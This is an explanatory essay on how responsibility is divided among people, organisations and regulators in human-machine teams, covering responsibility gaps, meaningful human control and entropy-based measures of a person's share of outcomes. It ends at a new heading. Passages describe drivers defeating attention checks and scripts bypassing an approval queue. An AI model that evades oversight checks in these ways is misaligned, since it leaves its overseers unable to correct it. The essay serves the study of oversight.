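# Allocating responsibility in human-machine teams: individuals, organisations and public policy

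## Human-machine teams, kinds of responsibility and the three levels

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more partly autonomous machines whose separate tasks serve one overall goal. Examples include a driver and a car that steers itself on the motorway, a pilot and an autopilot, a radiologist and a program that marks suspicious scans, and a platoon and the drones that scout ahead of it. The people in the team rarely built the machine and often did not choose it. Designers decided how it behaves, a manufacturer sold it, an employer bought it and wrote the instructions for its use, and a regulator set the standard it had to meet. Each of these parties has duties meant to prevent accidents, and any of them may have to answer for an accident that does happen. Moral philosophy, law, human factors research and systems engineering all address how to allocate these duties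 and the responsibility for accidents.

### Teammate or tool

Human-machine teaming has no agreed definition. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, a legal article on blame in military teams, tested several definitions against examples. One requires goals that neither human nor machine could reach alone, which excludes much driving, since a person or a computer can drive a car unaided. Another requires humans and machines to make up for each other's limitations in pursuit of shared goals. This fits less well when an operator at home monitors an armed drone flying abroad, because the two share a goal but their relation looks more like supervision. Military usage is looser. The UK's Ministry of Defence refers to the effective integration of humans, AI and robotics into warfighting systems, and the US Department of Defense has no strict definition. Walker-Munro and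 Assaad identify two-way communication as the common feature, in which the machine displays what its sensors pick up and the human sends commands back.

*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, objects to the word "shared". A soldier's goals are largely qualitative, while the machine optimises a numerical function that its developers wrote. Since these are different kinds of goal, a designer can at most align both with the purpose of the whole system. Defining a team by separate tasks that serve one overall goal is consistent with that point. This definition also includes the pair of one driver and one car, which the article excludes because it reserves teaming for larger groups. Any account of responsibility in this field needs to include that pair, because it must cover the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona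 in 2018, which had a single safety driver.

A teammate differs from a tool in how much the person has to anticipate. When a driver presses a brake pedal, the car brakes at once and in proportion. The Australian article describes ordinary human-machine interaction in much the same way. A person pushes a button or reads a dial, the machine responds immediately, and little uncertainty remains on either side. A car that brakes on its own when its radar picks up an obstacle has a task of its own, and its driver must work out what it will do next, which depends partly on the driver. The difference is one of degree, but it matters for responsibility, because with a tool it is usually plain whose decision led to the result. It is less plain in a case Walker-Munro and Assaad imagine, in which a pilot relies on sensor drones that classify a convoy's vehicles as military targets, attacks the convoy,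 and it turns out to carry refugees.

### Senses of responsibility

Suppose a woman supervises a driverless delivery van from a control room. Her employer has told her to take over whenever the van signals for help. One foggy evening, it signals a second before reaching a stationary car. She swerves, and the van hits a cyclist whom neither she nor its cameras had detected. Whether she is responsible depends on what "responsible" means. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) distinguish four senses of responsibility, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and accountability is a fifth.

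| Sense | What has to hold | The van's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned duty | A task, moral duty or legal duty attaches to the person's role | Has it: taking over was her job |
| Causal contribution | The act was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome | Has it: fog, late signal and speed would not have hurt this cyclist without her swerve |
| Moral responsibility | The person caused the outcome, could in practice have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it | Lacks it: she could not foresee the cyclist, and a second left her little real choice |
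| Legal liability (here, for negligence) | The person owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers | Probably lacks it: a reasonable operator would have done no better |
| Accountability | Someone may demand an explanation, judge it and impose consequences | Has it: her employer and the investigators can question her |

The assigned duty is forward-looking because it was in place before the van left the depot. The other four are backward-looking and arise only once something has happened. Porter and colleagues argue that nobody is morally responsible or liable for an outcome unless they helped to cause it, and that liability also requires a legal duty. None of these conditions is sufficient, so finding out who caused the crash, or whose job it was to prevent it, does not establish who is morally responsible or liable. People easily confuse these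 senses of responsibility. NHS England advises its incident investigators to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame.

Authors use "accountability" in different senses. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for deserving blame. The political scientist Mark Bovens uses "accountability" for a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question the actor, pass judgement and impose consequences. Bovens's sense is more useful here because a person can owe an explanation without being to blame, and the van's operator owes one.

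The van fits only the first two rows of the table, and the first only in part. It had a task, and it helped to cause the collision. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have no legal duties, since no legal system treats it as a person, and no moral duties, since it cannot choose to act otherwise. Companies and public bodies can have both legal and moral duties. This matters for the operator because her employer gave her a duty she could not carry out with a second's notice, and people well above her in the organisation decided to give it to her.

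### Individual, organisational and policy levels

The individual level covers the people who act, including drivers, pilots, clinicians and remote operators, as well as the engineer who sets the threshold for an alert and the manager who draws up the shifts. The organisational level covers manufacturers, software suppliers and deployers, which are the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals, airlines, haulage firms and armed forces. These organisations decide on training, staffing, procedures and what the system records. The policy level covers legislators, regulators, licensing authorities and courts. Cornelia Walther, writing for the Wharton business school, draws the same divisions and adds a fourth, global level for bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations agencies. Those bodies can be included in the policy level because they also set norms for others to follow.

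A level is a place in society, which is not quite the same as a type of actor. A regulator is an organisation with staff and a budget, but it belongs to the policy level because it makes rules for others. A failure may also show up at a different level from the one where someone could have prevented it. Walther describes a hospital network that introduced an AI tool for finding lung nodules at 23 sites. At the better-performing sites, radiologists had trained to interpret the tool's confidence scores and knew when to question its findings. Elsewhere they either accepted its conclusions without scrutiny or largely ignored them. Walther treats this as a matter for the individual level, but radiologists don't arrange their own training programmes, so the errors at the weaker sites seem at least as much the organisation's as theirs.

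Duties change as they pass between levels. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) traces this change from public policy down to the individual. A principle such as human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for emergency triage systems, becomes an organisation's checklist or audit trail. The checklist then becomes a prompt that the operator must confirm on her screen. Longo worries that the operator may keep formal responsibility while losing any practical means to interrupt or disagree. A legislature could believe in good faith that it had put a human in charge, even though the operator might only be able to confirm prompts.

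### Many hands and the responsibility gap

When so many parties at three levels are involved, it can be hard to hold anyone responsible. Political theorists named this the problem of many hands, and Dennis Thompson wrote about it in 1980 with public officials in mind. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) lists the parties involved in a single automated car. A driver operates it. One company built the car, a second supplied the digital systems, a third developed the machine learning inside them, and data from other drivers shaped its behaviour. One agency sets standards for the vehicle, another regulates traffic and a third licenses the driver. After a crash, each party can blame another. In Longo's list of excuses, data scientists say they only selected the best metrics, quality assurance says it confirmed that the system met its requirements,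 management says it relied on expert advice, lawmakers cite the certification, and operators say the system acted by itself.

The phrase "many hands" refers to two different problems. In some cases, someone is culpable but outsiders cannot identify them, and better records would help. In others, every contribution was small and reasonable, so even complete records would not reveal a culprit.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn produce the second kind of case even without many people involved. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can know about and control. An ordinary machine's operating manual specifies what it will do, so the operator is responsible when the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. This division fails for a learning machine because it changes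 its own rules while in use. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that steers using stored images of the ground it has crossed, each with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. The rover falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led there, and the programmer wrote a suitable algorithm and implemented it correctly. The fatal choice depended on data the rover gathered after landing. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its makers cannot remove them all beforehand. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them, and that society will not give up such machines to avoid the problem.

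Two points in the paper limit this conclusion. Before discussing the learning rover, Matthias describes a simpler one, which a technician on Earth loses in a sandstorm because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. He accepts that nobody is responsible for that loss and that society bears the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance. Accidents without fault are therefore not new, but learning machines make them much more common. Matthias also concedes, in a footnote about lifts that learn the traffic in a building, that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling them without proper warning of the dangers. A manufacturer that cannot predict a particular error may still know that errors will occur. The responsibility gap therefore concerns the machine's individual acts, while the decision to release it remains within someone's knowledge and control.

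Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that systems that don't learn can also produce gaps. Matthias described the culpability gap, in which a crash was avoidable but each person involved has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that if such excuses become routine, designers and operators will have less reason to take care, victims will be less likely to get compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

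The moral accountability gap concerns explanation rather than blame. A doctor who relies on a deep-learning system for a diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient why the system reached it, and the system's designers may not know either. When a public official owes the explanation, the failure becomes a public accountability gap. Case officers in welfare agencies once made discretionary decisions face to face with citizens. As agencies automated, that discretion moved to programmers and data analysts, whose work outsiders rarely see and many of whom work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors in some US states who could not or would not explain why the benefits systems had failed.

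The active responsibility gap is the forward-looking one, and it can exist before any harm occurs. It can arise because people do not recognise an obligation or because they cannot meet it. For example, a manager at a software company may sincerely believe that minimising the harm her product does is not part of her job. Soldiers with a new AI-based weapon may know exactly what the law of war requires of them but break it because they lack training or are under pressure from superiors.

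Separating the gaps is useful because a remedy for one may leave the others open. A diagnostic system that displayed its reasoning would help the doctor but not the manager. A compensation fund would pay victims without explaining anything to them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing whole systems for meaningful human control, meaning that the system responds to relevant human reasons and its outcomes can be traced to a person able to answer for them.

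### Doubts about the gap

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller grant that machines will sometimes do harm for which nobody is culpable, but they argue that society already accepts this when a bridge falls even though its engineers took all reasonable precautions. They would extend the same tolerance to AI, provided that the technology lowers the total risk and keeps the risk to each person as low as is feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they call this answer close to question-begging. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers are still arguing about what it means for a system whose behaviour emerges from several companies' work. The objection has force for now, though it will weaken wherever regulators and courts settle a standard.

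Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, also accepts that autonomous machines can generate gaps but denies that they need trouble anyone. Marc Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this position is incoherent, because a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This argument is about words, and a sceptic could answer it by dropping the word "gap". Whether harms for which nobody is blamed lead to carelessness or leave victims worse off would still be an open and largely empirical question.

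Other critics doubt that the responsibility gap is a distinct problem. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that it reduces either to the problem of many hands or, for those who accept that groups can be responsible as groups, to the question of collective agency. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

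Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), sees an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. He means responsibility as answerability, which is owing others one's reasons for what one did. He proposes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that kind, whether or not they were at fault. His model is a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but he would wrong the family a second time if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him. He owes them an account, even if he can say only that he did his best and failed. Kiener then extends the idea to a case involving several people. An engineer's software speeds a car up when it mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road, and the owner has fitted fuel-saving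 tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash that follows, but each person must answer for all of it, because answerability does not shrink as more people share it.

By this standard, the van's operator owes the cyclist an answer, and so do the people who set the timing of the alert. Kiener presents the view as an inference to the best explanation and acknowledges that the argument is not conclusive. Others reject the view. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people answer only for what reflects their judgement, and there was nothing wrong with the lorry driver's judgement. Even if Kiener is right, the culpability gap remains, because owing an explanation does not make a blameless person culpable. The cyclist also faces many people who each owe an answer, which in practice may feel much like the problem of many hands.

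Much of the disagreement is about what being responsible involves. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces it to an old dispute about the reactive attitudes, philosophers' name for responses such as resentment and gratitude. People who take responsibility to mean being a fair target for resentment will find many machine-caused harms for which no one is responsible, while those who take it to mean owing an answer will nearly always find someone who is.

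### Control loops

Blame and answers come after the event, but preventing the next harm depends on who can still change what the machine and its users do. Engineers analyse this with the control loop, a cycle in which a controller acts on a process, observes the result and adjusts its next action. Suppose a driver wants to hold 100 kilometres an hour. When the speedometer falls to 95, she presses the accelerator, and as the speed rises she eases off. The speedometer reading is feedback, information about the results of an action that returns to whoever can change the next action. Feedback always arrives after the error has begun. Feedforward acts on a disturbance before it has any effect, as when the driver sees a hill ahead and presses the pedal before the car slows. This saves time, but it relies on her knowing how the car takes hills, and if she has misjudged it she will find out only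 from the speedometer. A person supervising an automated system uses both feedback and feedforward. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) summarises the engineer Thomas Sheridan's five functions of a supervisor: planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Planning and teaching are feedforward. Monitoring and intervening use feedback during the task, and learning carries feedback from one task to the next. The van's operator also had feedback, but it came a second before the crash, when she could make little use of it. If the same information had gone to the engineers who set the timing of the alert, they could still have used it to change the next journey.

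## Matching a person's responsibility to ability and authority

The operator of the delivery van had permission to steer and a duty to do so, but with a second's notice she could not do it safely. In 2012 the engineer Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed a rule that excludes assignments like hers. A person's ability should be at least as great as their authority, and their authority at least as great as their responsibility:

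ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

### The terms of the rule

In this account, controlling a situation means influencing it so that it develops the way the controller prefers. This usually requires repeatedly perceiving, choosing an action and acting. Ability covers all of these steps and the resources they need, such as time, tools and staff, so a skilled driver without enough time lacks the ability. Authority is what the person is allowed to do, and the system's designer usually fixes it in advance. Responsibility here is both forward-looking and backward-looking.

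The three terms have no common unit, so the signs are best read as a comparison of tasks. A person should be responsible only for tasks they have permission to perform, and should have permission only for tasks they are able to perform. It is unfair to blame someone for not doing what they could not do or had no right to do. It is also unwise to give someone authority they cannot use well, even if nobody would blame them for the result. For example, giving an untrained passenger a second steering wheel would be dangerous regardless of who was held responsible for a crash.

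The rule sets only an upper limit on responsibility, so by itself it would allow a system for which nobody was responsible. Flemisch and colleagues therefore add that whoever has more control should carry more responsibility, and that when a machine has control, the people behind the machine should carry the responsibility. They also note that ability and authority can create a duty, as when a bystander could easily have saved someone but did nothing.

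Authority can be divided into two kinds. Control authority is permission to carry out a share of the task, such as steering while the car manages the speed. Control change authority is permission to alter the shares. A driver uses it when she switches on automated steering, and a car uses it when it brakes for her in an emergency. Designers can also limit a car to proposing a change, which the driver may refuse. Control change authority deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a machine that may hand back control at any time can also hand back responsibility, whether or not the driver is ready.

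### Diagrams of ability, authority, control and responsibility

Flemisch and colleagues draw ability, authority, control and responsibility on a horizontal scale that runs from full human control to full machine control. A long bar above the scale covers the divisions of work that the human could manage, and one below covers those the machine could manage. Shorter bars mark the divisions that the designers have authorised, with a solid outline for the one in use and a dashed outline for the rest. Solid arrows show who may change the division, and dashed arrows show who may only propose a change. Vertical lines mark how much control each party actually exercises, and a letter R marks how they share responsibility.

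In a consistent system, the authority bars lie within the ability bars, and R sits close to the actual control. In the most extreme mismatch, the control lines are at the machine's end and R is at the human's end, so the automation does everything and the person is responsible for everything. The control lines may also fail to meet. If the driver believes the car is steering while the car's software registers the driver as steering, neither steers. Flemisch and colleagues consider this control deficit more dangerous than the opposite error, in which both steer against each other.

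Flemisch and colleagues tried the diagrams on prototype cars from HAVEit, a European research project. One diagram shows an emergency in which the driver would react too slowly. Her ability bar shrinks, and the car gains authority to take over. She keeps the authority to override it but no longer has the ability to do so well. The designers knowingly accepted this breach of the rule because the law at the time required that a driver could always override the automation. The diagrams are good at exposing such compromises but less good at measuring them, since, as Flemisch and colleagues concede, responsibility assigned in advance is hardly ever a precise number.

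### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A car drives itself along a motorway at 108 kilometres an hour, or 30 metres a second. Its driver may read, but she must take over when an alert sounds. According to the manual, she is responsible for the car from that moment. The sensors detect a closed lane 120 metres ahead, which gives her four seconds. A driver who has been reading needs seven seconds to look up, understand the scene and steer into the next lane, so she cannot do this in time.

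Her authority matches her responsibility, because she may take the wheel at any time and the manual asks nothing of her that she may not do. The failure is in ability, which falls three seconds short of both. Several changes might seem to help:

| Change | Effect | Does the rule now hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the closure at 210 metres | She has seven seconds | Yes, because her ability has grown |
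| Keep the sensors but drive at 60 km/h | 120 metres now lasts 7.2 seconds | Yes, for the same reason |
| Forbid reading, so that a takeover needs three seconds | She can act within the four seconds | Only if drivers do keep watching |
| Let the car stop itself within 90 metres, with the manufacturer answerable for the stop | She no longer has to do anything in time | Yes for the stop, because responsibility for it has moved |
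| Lock the steering wheel during the alert | She loses authority she could not use | No, because the manual still holds her responsible |
| Print a sterner warning in the manual | Nothing changes on the road | No |

If seven seconds were only the median, half the drivers would still be late after the improvements in the first two rows, so a designer would have to plan for slow drivers.

The successful changes are of two types, which Jarmak (2026) describes in general terms in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a monograph on software-writing AI. When a role's responsibility exceeds its control, an organisation can give the role the authority, access, tools and time it lacks, or move the responsibility to whoever already has them. The HAVEit designers did some of both. Their car gave up control only after clear signs that the driver had taken it, such as force on the wheel or a pedal. If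 the driver did not respond in time, the car stopped safely on its own.

### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control began as a demand in the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a theory with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to relevant human reasons. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both how it works and what is morally at stake. Tracing thus adds a minimum requirement that the ability rule lacks, which is that somebody must be in a position to answer for the system.

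Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, use a thermometer to explain tracking. The mercury tracks temperature because its level changes with temperature and not with humidity. Even if it drove smoothly, a car that slowed for its passengers' comfort but not for children near the road would track the wrong reasons.

Because these conditions are too abstract to build from, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four design properties from them. First, designers should define a moral operational design domain, which covers the situations where the system ought to operate as well as those where it can. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but ought not to be. Second, the people and the machine should have compatible representations of the task, their surroundings and each other's limits. Third, the relevant people should have enough ability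 and authority to act on their responsibility, which applies Flemisch and colleagues' rule to AI. Fourth, explicit links should connect the machine's actions to decisions by people who know they are morally responsible, which means keeping records of decisions about design, use and policy.

The requirement of ability and authority also applies beyond vehicles. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe an employer whose software scores recorded job interviews using candidates' faces, words and tone of voice. A manager sets the pass mark and has the final say on whom to hire, but the software gives no reasons for its scores. If she merely approves its list, she has authority without the ability to use it. A driver whose skills have faded through disuse is in the same position. Timing matters too. An alarm raised only at the last second limits a driver, much as assessments delivered after the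 hiring round limit the employer.

### NATO's six dimensions of human control

"Ability" covers many things, so a designer who learns only that an operator lacks it does not know what to fix. A NATO research team split human control into six dimensions. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish describe them as varying in degree and changing as a situation develops. The table applies them to the driver who has four seconds.

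| Dimension | What it measures | The driver with four seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How many of the available courses of action the user can choose | Wide on paper: she may brake, steer or do nothing |
| Ability to affect the system | Whether the controls let the user change its behaviour, now or in advance | High: wheel and pedals work |
| Time | Whether the user can take in information, decide and act soon enough | Too little |
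| Understanding of the situation | Whether the user knows enough to make an informed choice | Poor until she has looked up |
| Understanding of the system | Whether the user knows its state and the basis of its decisions | Depends on what the alert tells her |
| Prediction | Whether the user can foresee how the system and its surroundings will behave | Depends on experience and training |

Of the six dimensions, freedom of choice is close to authority, and most of the others are parts of ability. None of them concerns who should answer for the result, so they can be used to test an assignment of responsibility but not to make one. The driver does well on the two dimensions that an inspector could check in a parked car, which is one reason a person can look more in control than they are.

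Boardman and McNeish also consider cases in which nobody can supervise a system while it operates. An enemy may jam communications, or a system that shoots down incoming missiles may have to fire faster than a person can decide. People then have to exercise control beforehand, by limiting where, when and how the system may act and by setting conditions that make it abort.

### People further from the controls

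The driver depends on people she will never meet to lengthen the warning she gets. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) places them in a framework of three layers. The machine and its user are at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. The middle layer contains designers, manufacturers and trainers, and the machine's immediate surroundings. Government, regulators and society form the outer layer. Calvert calls agents near the machine's operation proximal and those further away distal.

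The framework also covers how control improves. A driver gains ability through experience, and a learning machine may do the same. Calvert calls this implicit proximal updating. In explicit distal updating, someone further from the task decides on a change, such as new software, a training course or a stricter regulation. In the motorway example, the driver might learn over several months that the car warns late, but only the manufacturer can make it warn earlier. Flemisch and colleagues likewise include a loop that carries experience back to the people who develop and evaluate the system.

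Calvert adds redundancy, which earlier theory of meaningful human control left out. If a person might fail to respond, a backup should be ready to respond instead.

Calvert built the framework by synthesising literature on defence, driving and healthcare, and did not test it on a working system. It helps users find people who might have control and ask the right questions about their knowledge and power to act, but it does not establish how much control any of them has. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to fit into the framework than tracing.

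### What drivers report and what they do

*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for tracking and tracing in everyday use. The researchers drew on 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, systems that steer, accelerate and brake while the driver supervises. They had found the drivers, mostly in North America, through Tesla groups on social media and through referrals. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. The team excluded the four interviews in German to avoid translation errors, leaving 99 for analysis.

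To assess tracking, the team searched the transcripts for passages about four safety features. They checked whether each feature had behaved as Tesla describes and whether the driver had felt safe and trusted it. Blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping met both tests in more than 80 per cent of instances. Emergency braking and collision warnings had a mixed record. Some drivers credited them with preventing a crash, while others described "phantom braking" for obstacles that did not exist. Features could also work as designed and still alarm people, for example by keeping the car in its lane but passing too close to parked cars.

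To assess tracing, the team turned Tesla's instructions to drivers into criteria: stay alert, keep both hands on the wheel, be ready to correct the car, and accept responsibility for it. Nineteen drivers explicitly agreed that control and responsibility remained with them, and one expected to lose in court if he blamed Autopilot. Their driving habits varied more than their views on responsibility. Thirty-nine mentioned driving with both hands on the wheel and 13 with one, and several said they were less attentive with Autopilot than with the Beta, which they trusted less. These figures count only the drivers who raised a point, so they cannot be used to estimate how common each habit is.

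The drivers were volunteers from enthusiasts' groups describing their own behaviour, and Tesla had picked the Beta users partly by their safety scores. A more basic limit is that Suryana and colleagues treated the driver as the accountable person because Tesla's terms assign responsibility to the driver. The interviews can therefore show that drivers knew and accepted the assignment. They are much weaker evidence of whether it was fair, because drivers who called themselves "prepared" to intervene were judging their own ability, and nobody measured how quickly they could do so.

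A simulator experiment suggests that such opinions are a poor guide. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people overtake traffic on a two-lane road in a car that sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one mode, the driver and the automation shared the steering, both applying force to the wheel all the time. In the other, the car steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. Drivers reacted faster in the shared mode. Across trials, however, slower reactions went with higher ratings for "sufficient control", the opposite of what the team had expected. Complacency does not easily explain this, since the shared mode had both the faster reactions and the higher ratings. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may make drivers feel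 more in charge.

Drivers also rated the car as understanding them better when it resisted their steering less, although it was only following a pre-recorded path. The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from one university's community, and the team treats the results as preliminary. Even so, the results are reason enough not to accept a driver's confidence as proof of her ability.

### Responsibility for an earlier choice

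Suppose a driver switches on the automation and deliberately goes to sleep, so she can do nothing when the car drifts towards a barrier. It would be absurd for her to escape responsibility by making herself incapable, yet that seems to follow if responsibility can never exceed ability.

The absurdity disappears if the rule specifies when the person must have the ability and authority. Before the driver fell asleep, she was able to stay awake or pull over, and she had the authority to do either. The rule therefore allowed her to have a duty not to sleep at the wheel, and she broke it. What she could do in the final second is irrelevant to that charge. Similarly, a commander who sends out a weapon he cannot recall may be unable to affect the strike when it happens, but he can be responsible for the limits he set beforehand, provided he could foresee the danger.

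If the test is moved back to an earlier choice, that choice must pass it too. A driver who picks up her phone has made a choice, but one whose attention fades after two uneventful hours may not have, and a duty to remain fully alert throughout may exceed what most people can do. One of the interviewed Tesla users said of Autopilot, "I'm more letting my guard down", because he trusted it more. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) proposes that operators keep feeling responsible only while they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is even roughly right, reliable automation reduces the vigilance it depends on. The manufacturer can foresee this better than any one driver can, and its decision to design a system that relies on people watching was also an earlier choice.

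So the objection succeeds against a rule that considers only the moment of the crash, but it does not show that people can be responsible for what they were never able to influence. A hard question about degree remains, because the rule does not settle whether two drivers who make the same careless choice are equally responsible when only one of them hits somebody.

### Supervision that exists only on paper

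The other objection, which is harder to meet, is that an organisation can satisfy the rule in its documents by naming a supervisor, giving her a stop button and recording that she has completed the training. Boardman and McNeish call the result nominal human control, in which a person with little or no power over what happens is present mainly to satisfy policy or to absorb blame as a "moral crumple zone". *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports a workshop in which 11 experts from research, industry and government saw the same danger in automated driving. They considered it unrealistic to expect a driver to step in when a car has been driving itself. They also distinguished nominal liability from real responsibility, and warned that naming a liable person can leave the underlying problem unsolved. The workshop recorded the informed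 concerns of invited experts and made no measurements.

Government policy has the same weakness. Jarmak cites Ben Green, who compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the oversight the policies prescribed. The problem also occurred in one of Jarmak's own systems, where an approval queue was meant to hold certain actions until a person decided on them, but scripts bypassed it when components were missing.

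Safeguards that check on the supervisor help only up to a point. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Gershon, Haus and colleagues (2025) observed 14 first-time users of Tesla's Autopilot for a month. The drivers learned the sequence of attention reminders and found intervals in which they could do other things. One of the interviewed users kept a hand on the wheel "just enough to satisfy the torquing requirement". The sensor registers force on the wheel, so its record looks the same whether or not anyone is watching the road.

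This makes job descriptions and training certificates weak evidence of compliance, but it doesn't refute the rule, which concerns the ability people really have. Jarmak borrows four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: the person can stop or change the action, can get the information needed to judge it, can decide freely, and intends to do the job. Jarmak would test these conditions by using the person's own work access, not an administrator's, to send a real rejection through the system and check that the action stops.

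An equivalent test for cars would stage failures for ordinary owners who have used the system for weeks, because they may have lost an ability that a fresh and attentive test driver has. Some owners would respond in time and others would not, so somebody would still have to decide how many can fail to do so before the duty to take over must pass to someone else.

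## Measuring how much of an outcome a person determined

A person may be able and allowed to overrule a machine and still have little effect on what happens, because the machine is usually right and she usually agrees with it. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to measure how much of the outcome such a person determines on average. Logicians instead ask whether anybody could have prevented a particular outcome. Both groups use the word "responsibility", but they can disagree completely about the same person.

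### Entropy and the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, built their measure on entropy, which is information theory's standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right, and a coin with two heads has none. For an outcome Z whose possible values z have probabilities p(z), the formula is:

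H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Now let Z be what the human-machine team finally does, and let Y be everything the automation sensed, inferred and recommended. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows Y. The human share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the total:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

If the person added nothing, an observer who knew everything about the automation could predict every outcome. Whatever that observer cannot predict must come from the person. Douer and Meyer call this unpredictable share of the outcome the person's causal responsibility. It ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the person contributed, not how much they are to blame.

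Suppose a machine recommends accepting half of all items and rejecting the other half, and an operator has the final word. Five imaginary operators would score as follows:

| Operator | Total uncertainty (bits) | Uncertainty left for someone who knows the advice | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Departs from the advice at random one time in ten | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
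| Ignores the advice and tosses a coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses one recommendation in a thousand | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For the operator who departs from the advice one time in ten, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. The total uncertainty stays at 1 bit because she departs equally often from both kinds of advice, so half of the items are still accepted.

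### Noise and influence

The score of 0.47 is troubling because an operator who departs from the advice at random contributes no knowledge or judgement, yet appears to determine nearly half of the outcome. A colleague who overrules the machine just as often, but only when she has spotted a mistake, could get the same score. The contrarian, who always does the opposite of what the machine advises, scores 0 because anyone who knows the advice can predict what she will do. The measure also leaves out stakes, so the last operator in the table would still have a share of about 1 per cent even if she prevented a disaster each time she stepped in.

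The 0.47 is defensible as a statement about causes, because the random operator causes the loss when she spoils a good item that the machine would have accepted. It is much less defensible as a measure of control, though Douer and Meyer propose using such scores to measure how meaningful human control is. They assume only that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility, so a high score would not be enough to establish meaningful control. Even that assumption is doubtful for a supervisor who closely watches a machine that makes no mistakes during her shift. She never departs from its advice and so scores 0, although she could have stopped it at any time.

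In their 2018 paper, Douer and Meyer largely exclude the random operator by assuming that the combined system contains no internal noise. In their main example, the operator is also rational, knows how accurate the machine is and has her own source of information, so she overrules it only when the evidence justifies it. They assume that the probabilities stay constant, which rules out learning and fatigue. They also leave out time pressure, so the motorway driver's theoretical score would be the same whether she had four seconds or a minute. For systems that change, they suggest recalculating the share at intervals and testing how much the result depends on the assumptions.

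The main example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. If the operator and the designers have the same priorities, her share of the outcome depends mainly on how well she and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets, which engineers call sensitivity. Her share drops below 20 per cent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. If she has enough time to decide, requiring her approval for each shot gives her no larger share than letting her veto it, because she has the same information either way. Her share can rise if she and the designers weigh errors differently, since a more sensitive machine is less useful to her when it is set up for different priorities. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, her share rises from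 under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent when her threshold for firing and the designers' differ more than tenfold.

### A share of zero in a cheese factory

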